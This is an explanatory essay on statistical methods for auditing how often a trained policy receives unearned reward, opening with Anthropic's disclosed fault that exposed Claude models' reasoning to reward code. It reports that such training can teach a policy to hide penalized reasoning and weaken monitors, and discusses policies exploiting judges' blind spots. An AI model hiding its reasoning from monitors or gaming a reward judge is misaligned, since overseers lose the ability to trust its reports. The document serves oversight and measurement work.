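In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fault in the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic tries to keep this reasoning from affecting the reward, because a policy rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out whatever the reward penalizes. A technical error let the reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, and in some cases that code included models that score responses. All the affected episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

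*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that a person who read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code would probably have noticed the error if they knew to look for exposed reasoning. If the draws are independent and 8% of episodes show the error, the chance of drawing at least one such episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%.

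The argument depends on how common the fault is. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes revised estimates that Anthropic published in August 2026, giving the share of training episodes with exposed reasoning for several models:

| Model | Estimated share of episodes | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 93.5% |
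| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18.1% |

The lower figure for Mythos Preview hardly weakens Redwood Research's case, because the same check would probably have missed the problem in Opus 4.8. thezvi regards all the estimates as lower bounds, since Anthropic several times thought it had removed almost every source of exposure and then found more.

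An earlier and separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. A sample of 100 episodes would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one, and reaching a 95% chance would have required at least about 30,000. Redwood Research concedes that such a fault is harder to spot and suggests an automated test that alters the reasoning, leaves the rest of the episode unchanged, and checks whether the reward changes. A computer can run this test on far more episodes than a person can read. Over-crediting has no equally simple test, because someone still has to decide how much credit the answer deserved.

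Finding a fault also takes less evidence than measuring its rate. A single exposed reasoning trace proves that the fault exists, whether it came from a random draw or a lucky guess, and no confidence level is needed. If 8 of 100 random episodes showed the fault, the 95% lower bound on its rate would be about 4% and the 95% upper bound about 14%. That would justify fixing the code but leave a threefold uncertainty about how much of the training was affected.

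A clean sample of 100 episodes is even weaker evidence. It would have bounded the rate at 2.95%, which is above the estimated share for every model in the table except Mythos Preview, and so would fall well short of showing that the reasoning was never exposed to the reward.

The size of the fault matters because its effect on the model is hard to observe directly. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially reduced how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. The evidence for the reduction came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model pursues a secret side task.

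### Bounding mean severity

Over-crediting comes in degrees, unlike exposed reasoning, which is either present or absent. To bound mean severity, an auditor could count every response with any over-crediting as fully over-credited and use the binomial bound. For the 200 responses, this gives a bound of 14.2%, six times the sample mean, because a severity of 0.1 counts as 1.

The textbook alternative, the normal approximation, adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample mean, which gives an upper bound of 3.4% here. It is least reliable when most severities are zero and a few are large. Suppose 1% of responses are wholly over-credited and the rest are clean. A sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no bad responses, in which case the standard deviation and the upper bound are both zero. The method therefore fails at least 13% of the time, more than twice its stated rate of 5%.

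Financial auditors found decades ago that standard confidence intervals can be unreliable when most sampled items contain no error, as is typical in a set of accounts. National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reproduces simulations by Frost and Tamura in which all errors are overstatements. With 200 sampled items and an error rate of 8%, the true error exceeded the upper end of a 95% two-sided interval 10.1% of the time, against an intended 2.5%. With an error rate of 1%, it did so 32.7% of the time. Student's t and the usual bootstrap methods do not solve the problem. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) lists both among methods known to miss their stated confidence for some distributions.

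Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that works for any distribution between 0 and 1:

U = sample mean + √(ln 20 / 2n)

The 20 comes from the 5% error rate. For 200 reviews, the second term is 8.7 points, so the bound is 11.0%. The term is the same whether the severities are all zero or spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the method needs more reviews than necessary when a policy is mostly clean. The term also shrinks slowly, taking 600 reviews to reach 5 points and 14,979 to reach 1 point.

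*CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmark results, meets the same difficulty. In one of its audits only 16 of 200 sampled items had a nonzero difference, yet Hoeffding's margin was 0.192 either way, as it would have been for any data. The paper recommends an empirical Bernstein bound for such cases, which uses the sample's own variance V. For an upper bound on severity the formula is

U = sample mean + √(2V ln 40 / n) + 7 ln 40 / (3(n − 1))

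The 200 responses have a variance of 0.0092, so the Bernstein bound is 8.5%. Half of that comes from the bound's last term, which doesn't depend on the data and is large in small samples. In simulations for *CleanScore*, the Bernstein bound was wider than Hoeffding's in every setting with a sample size of 50. It was also very conservative, with coverage of at least 99.98% in all 36 settings.

### Bounding a mean by betting

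Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get tighter bounds by turning each possible value of the mean into a gambling game. To test whether mean severity could be as high as m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that severities will be lower than m. After each review, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(m − s)

where s is the severity the expert found and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the review. If the true mean is m or more, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The auditor therefore rejects every m for which the gambler reaches $20. The upper bound is the largest value that survives.

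With a constant bet of λ = 1 on each of the 200 responses, a gambler testing a mean of 6% has their money multiplied by 1.06 for each clean response and by 0.26 for each response with a severity of 0.8. The gambler ends with about $287, so the auditor rejects 6%. A test of 4% ends with only about $5, so 4% remains possible. The resulting upper bound is 4.7%, which is less than half of Hoeffding's bound and has the same kind of guarantee.

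The bound depends on the bet. With λ = 0.5, for example, it is 5.6%. An auditor who tried several bets and reported the lowest bound would therefore lose the guarantee. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapt the bet to the data after each review, using only the results so far. The reviews must also be in random order. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* shuffles the data before betting, because an order that depends on the scores would invalidate the game.

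Betting bounds have no simple formula and must be computed numerically, which *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) names as their drawback. They are useful when severities lie between the extremes, but unnecessary for yes-or-no failures, where the exact binomial method can be used. In a simulation with 200 observations and a true failure rate of 10%, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* obtained average upper bounds of 18.7% from Hoeffding, 15.6% from betting and 14.3% from the exact binomial method.

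### The bound that financial auditors use

In 1963, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells presented another solution, which he had developed with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan. According to National Academies Press, Stringer objected that standard methods could give different answers for two error-free samples, when an auditor would want the same conclusion from both.

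Accountants call the overstated share of an item's recorded value its taint. Taint corresponds to severity, with the judge's reward as the recorded value and the expert's score as the correct value. The Stringer bound assumes that items can only be overstated, and by no more than their full value. Severity meets both conditions because it runs from 0 to 1.

Let U(j) be the upper bound on prevalence after j failures in n reviews, and arrange the severities from largest to smallest as z₁, z₂ and so on. The Stringer bound is

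U(0) + [U(1) − U(0)]z₁ + [U(2) − U(1)]z₂ + …

The calculation starts from the bound for a sample with no flawed responses. Each flawed response then adds part of the increase that a complete failure would have caused. The result equals the zero-failure bound if every severity is zero, and the binomial bound if every flawed response is wholly over-credited.

Auditors often replace the binomial values of U(j) with slightly larger ones from the Poisson distribution, which are easier to tabulate. For the 200 responses, the parts are:

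| Part of the sample | Increase in U(j) | Multiplied by severity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 1.50 points | – | 1.50 points |
| Two responses at 0.8 | 1.65 points | × 0.8 | 1.32 points |
| Six responses at 0.3 | 4.07 points | × 0.3 | 1.22 points |
| Twelve responses at 0.1 | 7.31 points | × 0.1 | 0.73 points |

The total is about 4.8%, or 4.7% with binomial values. Nearly a third of it would remain if the expert had found nothing wrong.

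The weakness of the Stringer bound is theoretical. *On the asymptotic behaviour of the Stringer bound* (Pap and van Zuijlen, 1996) noted that auditors had found the bound conservative in practice, but that nobody had rigorously proved this or found a counterexample. *Modified Stringer bounds* (Pap and van Zuijlen, 2000) reports a proof that, in the limit of large samples, the real confidence is at least the stated level whenever that level is 50% or more. It can fall short at stated levels below 50%, but no auditor would use those.

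For a sample of fixed size, the known guarantee for the Stringer bound is very weak. A result by Bickel shows that when the stated confidence is 95%, the real confidence is at least 0.95ⁿ⁺¹, which is about 0.003% for 200 reviews. Even this result requires conditions on the distribution of taints. In 2021, *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* still described coverage at the usual confidence levels as unknown. The case for using the bound at n = 200 therefore rests on simulations, which National Academies Press considers strong evidence that the real confidence is at least the stated level. The simulations also suggest that the bound can be too high. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* describes it as widely used and too conservative.

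A small change gives a bound that is proven to hold at every sample size. For each response, the auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records a failure if the number is no larger than the severity. A response with severity 0.3 is recorded as a failure 30% of the time. The recorded failures have the same mean as the severities, so the exact binomial bound applies. Accountants call this the "my dollar right or wrong" method, and Pap and van Zuijlen prove that in large samples its actual confidence is closer to the stated level than Stringer's.

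However, the result depends partly on luck. The 200 responses would produce 4.6 failures on average, but three or six would be unsurprising. Three failures would give a bound of 3.8%, and six would give 5.8%. Two auditors with identical expert scores could therefore publish different bounds, and a dishonest auditor could keep drawing random numbers until the result looked good.

| Method | Upper bound on mean severity | Guarantee with 200 reviews |
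|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 3.4% | None, and often too low for skewed data |
| Betting, λ = 1 | 4.7% | Proved, if λ is chosen in advance |
| Stringer with Poisson factors | 4.8% | Supported by simulations but unproved |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.5% | Proved |
| Hoeffding | 11.0% | Proved |

On this sample, the betting method does at least as well as Stringer and comes with a proof, so an auditor of model responses has little reason to prefer Stringer unless the calculation has to be done by hand. The audit plan should specify the method. *CleanScore* reports that its Bernstein bound was added after the real data had been analyzed, and recommends that future audits register the method beforehand.

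### Reviewing more of the high-reward responses

A simple random sample consists mostly of ordinary responses, but an auditor may have reason to look more closely at the highest-scoring ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues from a theoretical analysis that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among high-reward responses, where the reward fails to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones.

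Suppose a population has 10,000 responses, of which 1,000 have a reward of at least 0.9. The auditor randomly draws 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,000. The expert finds a mean severity of 10% in the high-reward group and 1% in the rest. Averaging all 200 severities gives 5.5%, which is badly misleading because half the sample came from a tenth of the population. Weighting each group by its true share gives the right estimate:

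0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

Each reviewed high-reward response stands for 10 responses, and each of the others stands for 90.

Whether the extra reviews help depends on how much severity varies within each group. If the standard deviation is 0.25 in the high-reward group and 0.05 in the rest, the standard error of the weighted estimate is 0.51 points. A simple random sample would need about 350 reviews to match that. The best split allocates reviews in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. In this example, 71 reviews should go to high-reward responses and 129 to the others, so the high-reward group gets just over a third of the reviews despite having five times the standard deviation.

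Oversampling high-reward responses can also loosen the bound for the whole population. Suppose all 200 reviewed responses are clean. The auditor can bound prevalence in the high-reward group at 3.0%, whereas a simple random sample of 200 would have included only about 20 such responses and given a bound of 13.9%. For the whole population, however, the simple random sample gives a tighter bound of 1.5%. With oversampling, the auditor can compute a 97.5% confidence bound for each group to get 95% confidence overall. Both bounds are 3.6%, so the population bound is also 3.6%. It is looser because the 9,000 ordinary responses received only 100 reviews, and clean results among the high scorers do not tighten the bound for the ordinary group.

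Reweighting also affects bounds on a mean, because a severity multiplied by its weight can exceed 1. If half the draws come from the ordinary responses, which make up 90% of the population, the largest possible weighted severity is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If only 5% of draws come from them, it is 18, and one bad answer in that group can dominate the estimate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which develops betting bounds for audits of dataset labels, limits each bet according to the largest weighted value the next review could produce. The less often an auditor samples a group relative to its size, the smaller the bets and the more slowly the bound improves. If a group gets no reviews, the auditor has to assume its severity could be as high as 1.

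Financial auditors usually make each item's chance of selection proportional to its recorded value, rather than using fixed groups. This is called monetary-unit sampling because it is equivalent to drawing individual dollars at random and examining the item each dollar belongs to. To audit a policy, the auditor would draw responses in proportion to their reward. The plain average of the sampled severities then estimates the unearned share of all reward. In the earlier example of two responses with unequal rewards, it gives the correct 25%, rather than the 55% given by ordinary mean severity. The auditor doesn't need to reweight the sample if the goal is to estimate the unearned share.

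*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the betting approach to this kind of sampling. The goal is to estimate the misstated fraction of a set of transactions to a chosen accuracy and confidence while reviewing as few transactions as possible. The auditor can use almost any random rule to pick the next transaction, because the method weights each result according to its chance of selection. The auditor can therefore use other information, such as a model's prediction, to direct the sampling towards transactions that are likely to be misstated. A poor prediction wastes reviews but does not invalidate the bound, because the weights depend only on the known selection probabilities.

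### Reviewing several responses to the same prompt

Algorithms such as GRPO sample responses in groups, so a developer's training logs may contain 8 or 16 answers to every prompt. If the judge misreads a criterion for one answer, it will probably misread it for the other answers to the same prompt. If experts review all 8 answers to each of 100 prompts, they produce 800 reviews, but the later reviews for each prompt add less information than the first.

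The within-group correlation ρ measures this overlap. It is 0 if the severity of one answer reveals nothing about the others to the same prompt, beyond what the overall average already reveals, and 1 if all the answers to a prompt have the same severity. With groups of m responses, the variance of the sample mean grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of 8 with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so the 800 reviews are worth about 178 independent ones. Financial auditors also use the design effect for planning, and *A Comparison of MUS Methods* uses it to choose sample sizes for monetary-unit sampling.

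If all 800 responses were clean, treating them as independent would bound prevalence at 0.37%, which seriously overstates the assurance. Using the effective sample size of 178 gives 1.7%, but this is an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of a mean and the correlation is usually an estimate. The auditor can get a safe bound by treating each prompt as one observation. If 100 randomly drawn prompts produce no failures, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.95% of prompts would produce any failure in a group of 8. The share of failed responses cannot exceed that share of prompts. For graded severity, the auditor can average the 8 severities for each prompt and apply a betting bound to the 100 averages.

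Reviewing one response per prompt avoids the problem, but it may not be the best use of an expert's time. Suppose an expert needs 8 minutes to understand a new prompt and its rubric, and another 2 minutes to grade each response. In 40 hours, with ρ = 0.5, the options include:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Total reviews | Equivalent independent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
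| 2 | 200 | 400 | 267 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 178 |

Two responses per prompt is slightly better than one, while eight is clearly worse than either, despite producing the most reviews.

The same effect limits the argument about Claude Mythos Preview. The 99.98% chance of catching an 8% fault holds only if each of the 100 episodes was an independent draw. Suppose that 8% of the training environments, the task settings in which episodes take place, were faulty and exposed the reasoning in every episode. A reviewer who picked 10 environments at random and read 10 episodes from each would have had only 10 independent chances to find a faulty environment, and the probability of finding at least one would have been 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

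This problem comes from drawing responses in batches, so an auditor can avoid it by spreading the reviews across prompts. Similar answers in the population do not cause it by themselves. If a policy added the same vague closing advice to every medical answer, a simple random sample would still estimate its prevalence correctly, because each draw gives every response the same chance of selection.

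## Combining a few expert labels with many automated scores

A stronger judge can estimate the severity of every response a checkpoint has produced, while an expert may have time to label only 200. The automated severities should not be reported on their own, because their average error is unknown. The auditor can estimate that error by having the expert label a random sample of the responses. Correcting for it often gives a tighter upper bound than the expert labels alone would. The calculations below assume that the expert never makes a mistake.

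### The difference estimator

Let sᵢ be the severity an expert would find in response i, and aᵢ the severity from an automated scorer. The scorer could be a stronger judge that marks the same rubric, with its marks taking the place of the expert's in the severity formula. The expert's severity is the automated severity plus a correction, sᵢ − aᵢ, and the same is true of the averages over all N responses:

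mean severity = mean of aᵢ + mean of (sᵢ − aᵢ)

The auditor can calculate the first average exactly, because the scorer has covered every response. The second is unknown, but an expert who labels n randomly drawn responses can estimate it. This gives the difference estimator:

estimate = mean of aᵢ over all N responses + mean of (sᵢ − aᵢ) over the n labelled responses

The formula comes from survey sampling. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from means to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and the method is now usually called by the paper's title.

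Only the average correction has sampling error, so the variance of the estimate is about σ²(s − a)/n, where σ(s − a) is the standard deviation of the corrections. With labels alone, it would be σ²(s)/n. Adding the automated scores therefore reduces the variance when the corrections vary less than the severities.

Suppose the scorer finds a mean severity of 1.8% across 20,000 responses, and the 200 responses that the expert labelled compare as follows:

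| Expert's severity | Automated severity | Responses | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 173 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 7 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 6 | +0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | +0.4 |

The corrections average 0.5 points, so the estimate is 1.8% + 0.5% = 2.3%, the same as the mean of the expert's labels. The labels have a standard deviation of 0.096 and the corrections one of about 0.05. The approximate 95% upper bounds are:

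labels alone: 2.3% + 1.645 × 0.096/√200 = 3.4%

labels and automated scores: 2.3% + 1.645 × 0.05/√200 = 2.9%

An expert working without the scorer would need more than 700 reviews to reach 2.9%.

If the 20,000 responses are a sample from a wider population, the variance gains a second term, σ²(a)/N, which is tiny here. Even if the auditor scored only 2,000 other randomly chosen responses automatically, the bound would still round to 2.9%.

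### Why a bad scorer does not invalidate the bound

Every response has the same chance of being labelled, so the average correction in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average across all responses, whatever the individual corrections are. If a scorer overstates every severity by 0.3, every correction is 0.3 lower and the error cancels. If it gives every response a severity of zero, the corrections are the expert's severities, and the estimate is the same as one from the labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimator is unbiased at every sample size.

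Correcting automated scores with expert labels depends on the labelled responses being a random sample. If the expert reads only the responses that the scorer flagged, the auditor can find the scorer's false alarms but not the exploitation it missed. The auditor also has to finalize the scorer before seeing the labels, because a scorer tuned on the 200 labelled responses will fit them better than it fits the other 19,800.

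A bound can be inaccurate even when the estimate is unbiased. Both bounds above use the normal approximation, which can be poor here because corrections can be as skewed as severities. If a scorer is exact except that it misses a rare exploit, the labelled sample may contain no response with that exploit. Every correction is then zero, and the upper bound equals the automated mean, which is too low.

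The betting method avoids this problem. For an upper bound, the gambler's money stays non-negative as long as no correction exceeds 1, so the auditor can use the same game on the corrections as on the severities. With λ = 1, the corrections in the table have an upper bound of about 2.2 points, which puts the bound on mean severity at 4.0%, compared with 4.7% from betting on the labels alone. Adding the automated scores therefore still tightens the bound when a proof is required, though the result is well above 2.9%.

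Hoeffding's inequality would be a poor choice here. Corrections can run from −1 to 1, twice the range of severities, so its margin doubles to 17.3 points and using the scorer makes the bound looser.

### How much a scorer can save

An inaccurate scorer can also widen the normal bound, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. If its severities had a standard deviation of 0.10 and no relationship to the expert's, the corrections would have a standard deviation of 0.139, and the bound would rise from 3.4% to 3.9%. *PPI++* fixes this with a weight λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the scorer (it has nothing to do with the size of a bet):

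estimate = λ × mean of aᵢ over all N responses + mean of (sᵢ − λaᵢ) over the n labelled responses

A weight of 0 ignores the scorer, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimator. When N is much larger than n, the best weight is the covariance of s and a divided by the variance of a. In the example, the best weight is about 1.6 because the scorer reports only half of each large over-credit. Using this weight lowers the approximate bound to 2.7%.

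With the best weight, the share of labels that a scorer saves is about ρ², where ρ is its correlation with the expert. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive this for comparisons between machine translation systems, and the same algebra applies to a single mean. For 200 labels with a standard deviation of 0.096 and a mean of 2.3%, the results are:

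| Correlation with the expert | Labels saved | Reviews that would do as well without the scorer | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200 | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 220 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 267 | 3.3% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 392 | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 | 2.8% |

A moderately good automated scorer adds little to the expert labels. For the corrections to have a standard deviation of 0.05, its scores must correlate with those labels at 0.85 or higher, which is hard for a model to reach because physicians themselves often disagree about borderline answers.

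The auditor must also choose the weight. Any weight chosen independently of the labels keeps the estimate unbiased, but calculating the weight from the same labels adds uncertainty. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies showing that this uncertainty can be substantial when labels are few. Taking the weight from an earlier audit avoids the problem, and an outdated weight only makes the bound looser.

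Automated scores can save even fewer labels when the auditor wants to know how much over-crediting has changed since before training. The two versions of the model usually do well or badly on the same prompts, so there is less difference for the scorer to detect. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* calculates the effect for a judge with the same error rate on both versions. If the versions' outcomes have a correlation of r across tasks and the judge's errors on them are uncorrelated, the proportional gain in effective labels is multiplied by 1 − r. For example, if the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the expert's labels, each label is worth 1.96 labels when measuring one model, a gain of 96%. With r = 0.6, the gain for the comparison is only 38%. In the paper's data on coding agents, adding the judge's scores to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval for a comparison by just 5%.

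### When the scorer shares the judge's blind spots

The scorer has to detect what the training judge missed. Suppose it is closely related to that judge and also accepts vague closing advice as a specific warning. In the sample of 200, it might then give zero severity to all eight responses that the expert rated 0.3 or 0.8, and score the rest as before. Its mean falls to 0.95%, and the average correction rises to 1.35 percentage points. The estimate is still 2.3%, but the corrections now have a standard deviation of 0.097, so the bound is 3.4% again. The 20,000 automated scores have added nothing, and even the best weight would save only about 2% of the labels.

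Training makes this more likely because it increases the share of answers that both models score too highly. The scorer can then be accurate on ordinary answers but nearly useless on the ones that contribute most to severity.

Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't help, because a response with a missed exploit has the same score as a sound one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes this point with a GPT-5 judge whose scores favoured the better response in 66.3% of comparisons. Calibration that preserved the scores' order left this almost unchanged at 66.5%, and a more flexible method with additional features lowered it to 58.8%.

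The labelled sample shows how weakly the scorer's severities correlate with the expert's, so the auditor can at least see that the scorer has failed. The scoring budget is wasted, but the audit doesn't give false assurance. An auditor who reported only the automated mean would have put severity at 0.95%, less than half the expert's figure.

### Correcting a rate for known error rates

Prevalence allows another kind of correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Let p be the true share of responses whose severity exceeds the threshold, and q the share that an automated detector flags. The detector's sensitivity, Se, is the share of over-credited responses that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of the remaining responses that it correctly leaves alone. Flags come from both groups:

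q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 8% of responses. The corrected prevalence of over-credited responses is (0.08 − 0.05)/0.75, or 4%. More than half of the flags are false alarms, because sound responses are much more common.

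In practice the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from expert labels, and those estimates have errors too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* builds confidence intervals that include this uncertainty. If the expert labels m₁ responses above the threshold and m₀ below it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

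Scoring more responses reduces only the first term. The denominator magnifies all three terms, and it is close to zero when the detector barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones. The published interval also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples.

In simulations where the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, with 200 labelled examples, these intervals covered the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals built from the uncorrected judge scores almost never covered it, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The method also worked on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, but the intervals for six models were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

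A valid correction can still be worse than ignoring the detector. Suppose the 200 expert labels are a random sample with 8 responses above the threshold, and the detector is the one described above. The approximate standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error of prevalence |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.2 points |
| Difference estimator with a weight of 1 | 1.7 points |
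| Difference estimator with the best weight | 1.2 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the detector's error rates. It does not use the direct evidence about prevalence, which is that 8 of 200 randomly drawn responses were bad. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the difference estimator always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes-or-no labels its best-weighted version has the lowest possible variance.

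When failures are rare, Rogan–Gladen needs an especially accurate judge to beat labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and automated scores are unlimited, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* implies that both must exceed about 85% when the true rate is 50%, and about 97% when it is 4%. The paper tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to reduce the number of labels needed. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

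Choi and colleagues obtained a similar result on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They had eight models check one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs, and estimated whether the Rogan–Gladen correction would require fewer human labels than direct review. It did in only 6 pairs. In the best case, GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B, direct review needed 1.45 times as many labels as the correction. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, yet the correction needed about four times as many labels as direct review. GPT-5.5 usually answers correctly, so a checker can be accurate by accepting nearly everything. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images, the correction did not save labels for any pair.

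These comparisons favor the automated checkers because they omit the effort of finding enough wrong answers to measure how often a checker accepts them. But they also omit the difference estimator with a tuned weight, which would benefit somewhat even from a weak checker.

### Using confidence to choose what to label

An auditor can also group responses by an automated signal before sampling, as the earlier example did with reward. Choi and colleagues group a model's answers by its stated confidence. The models were often badly overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by nearly 60 points. This overconfidence does not bias the estimate, because the confidence scores are used only to form the groups.

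Choi and colleagues tested stratifying by confidence on 8,000 answers from GPT-5.5, 80.5% of which were correct. They simulated audits with 200 labels and measured the typical error of the estimate. A simple random sample of that size would have an error of about 2.8 points. Splitting the labels between the groups in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46, so a proportional split could match the random sample with roughly a fifth fewer labels. An equal split was much worse than not stratifying, with an error of 4.56. Even an ideal split, which requires knowing the variation within each group in advance, only reduced the error to 2.41.

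In an audit of over-crediting, grouping by automated severity would probably be more useful than grouping by confidence. A policy can be rightly confident that its answer explains the bleeding risk well and still receive unearned credit for its closing advice. Multiple-choice answers are also either right or wrong, so the saving may be a different size when severity is graded.

The same paper calculates limits on the population's mean severity without assuming anything about how the labelled responses were selected. Each unlabelled response could then have any severity. With 200 labels out of 20,000 and a mean severity of 2.3% among the labelled responses, the population mean could be anywhere from 0.02%, if all the others are clean, to 99.02%, if all the others are wholly over-credited. These limits are certain to hold, but they are too wide to be much use. Random selection narrows them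 to an upper bound of a few percent. An auditor who lets the developer choose which responses to label can rely only on the wide limits.

### Calibration that goes stale during training

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure a detector's error rates once and reuse them for later checkpoints. The Rogan–Gladen correction seems to allow this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that it remains unbiased when the true rate of bad responses changes, as long as the detector's sensitivity and specificity do not. If the difference estimator uses old labels, it becomes biased when that rate changes, because its average correction depends on the share of responses that are bad.

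But training against a judge tends to change sensitivity, even if the detector itself stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of over-credited answers with confused dosage units, but only 10% of those with vague closing advice, which the training judge also over-credits. It wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. Training makes vague advice much more common:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
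|---|---|---|
| Responses with confused units | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Responses with vague closing advice | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| True prevalence | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| Detector's sensitivity | 80% | 24% |
| Responses flagged | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Prevalence after correction with the earlier error rates | 4.0% | 5.1% |

Prevalence has increased fivefold, but the corrected estimate has barely changed. The detector's sensitivity fell because sensitivity is an average over the kinds of over-crediting that occur, and training shifted the mix towards the kind the detector misses. Scoring more responses would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

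*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* gives a formula for the error. If ΔSe is the change in sensitivity and ΔF the change in the false-alarm rate (1 − Sp), then

error = [ΔSe × p + ΔF × (1 − p)] / (Se + Sp − 1)

where p is the new prevalence and the denominator uses the old error rates. Here it is −0.56 × 0.20 / 0.75, or −14.9 points. Dividing by a number below 1 magnifies the effect of the change, so an old correction can be worse than none.

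The paper measured this on 20 pairs of successive versions of a coding agent, with 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a project's own tests show whether the agent fixed a bug. Model judges assessed the same fixes. Comparing versions by the judges' uncorrected verdicts gave an error of 3.8 points. Correcting the newer version's results with the judges' error rates on the older version raised the error to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is noise, because the correction also magnifies sampling error in those rates.

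However, the judges' errors did change with the agents. Across eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, the judges accepted failed fixes more often from more capable configurations, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. These were successive public versions, not checkpoints of a policy trained against the judges. Training against a judge could change its error rates faster.

Some monitoring tools repeatedly score a fixed set of labelled answers and raise an alarm if the judge's agreement with the labels shifts. This can detect a silent update to the judge's model, but it can't detect an error that appears only in the new policy's answers, because the fixed set contains none of those answers.

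*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a more direct test, which is to label some of the new policy's responses and check whether the old calibration is right for them on average. For a deliberately unhelpful policy, the calibrated scores were too high by 0.31. When the calibration fails this test, the paper recommends recalibrating with the new policy's labels or relying on those labels alone.

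Passing such a test is weaker evidence that the calibration has held than failing it is that the calibration has drifted. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over 50 fresh labels has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a calibration that had drifted by one point would usually pass. A one-point error is serious when the quantity being estimated is only 2.3%. Using the fresh labels in the difference estimator is also simpler, because it corrects the drift without the auditor having to decide whether the drift is significant.

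Calibration can fail to generalize even when no policy has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. Wahi tuned the judge's instructions on 15 code directories until its scores exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of them. With the same instructions, its scores matched on only 51.9% of the full suite of 54 directories. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

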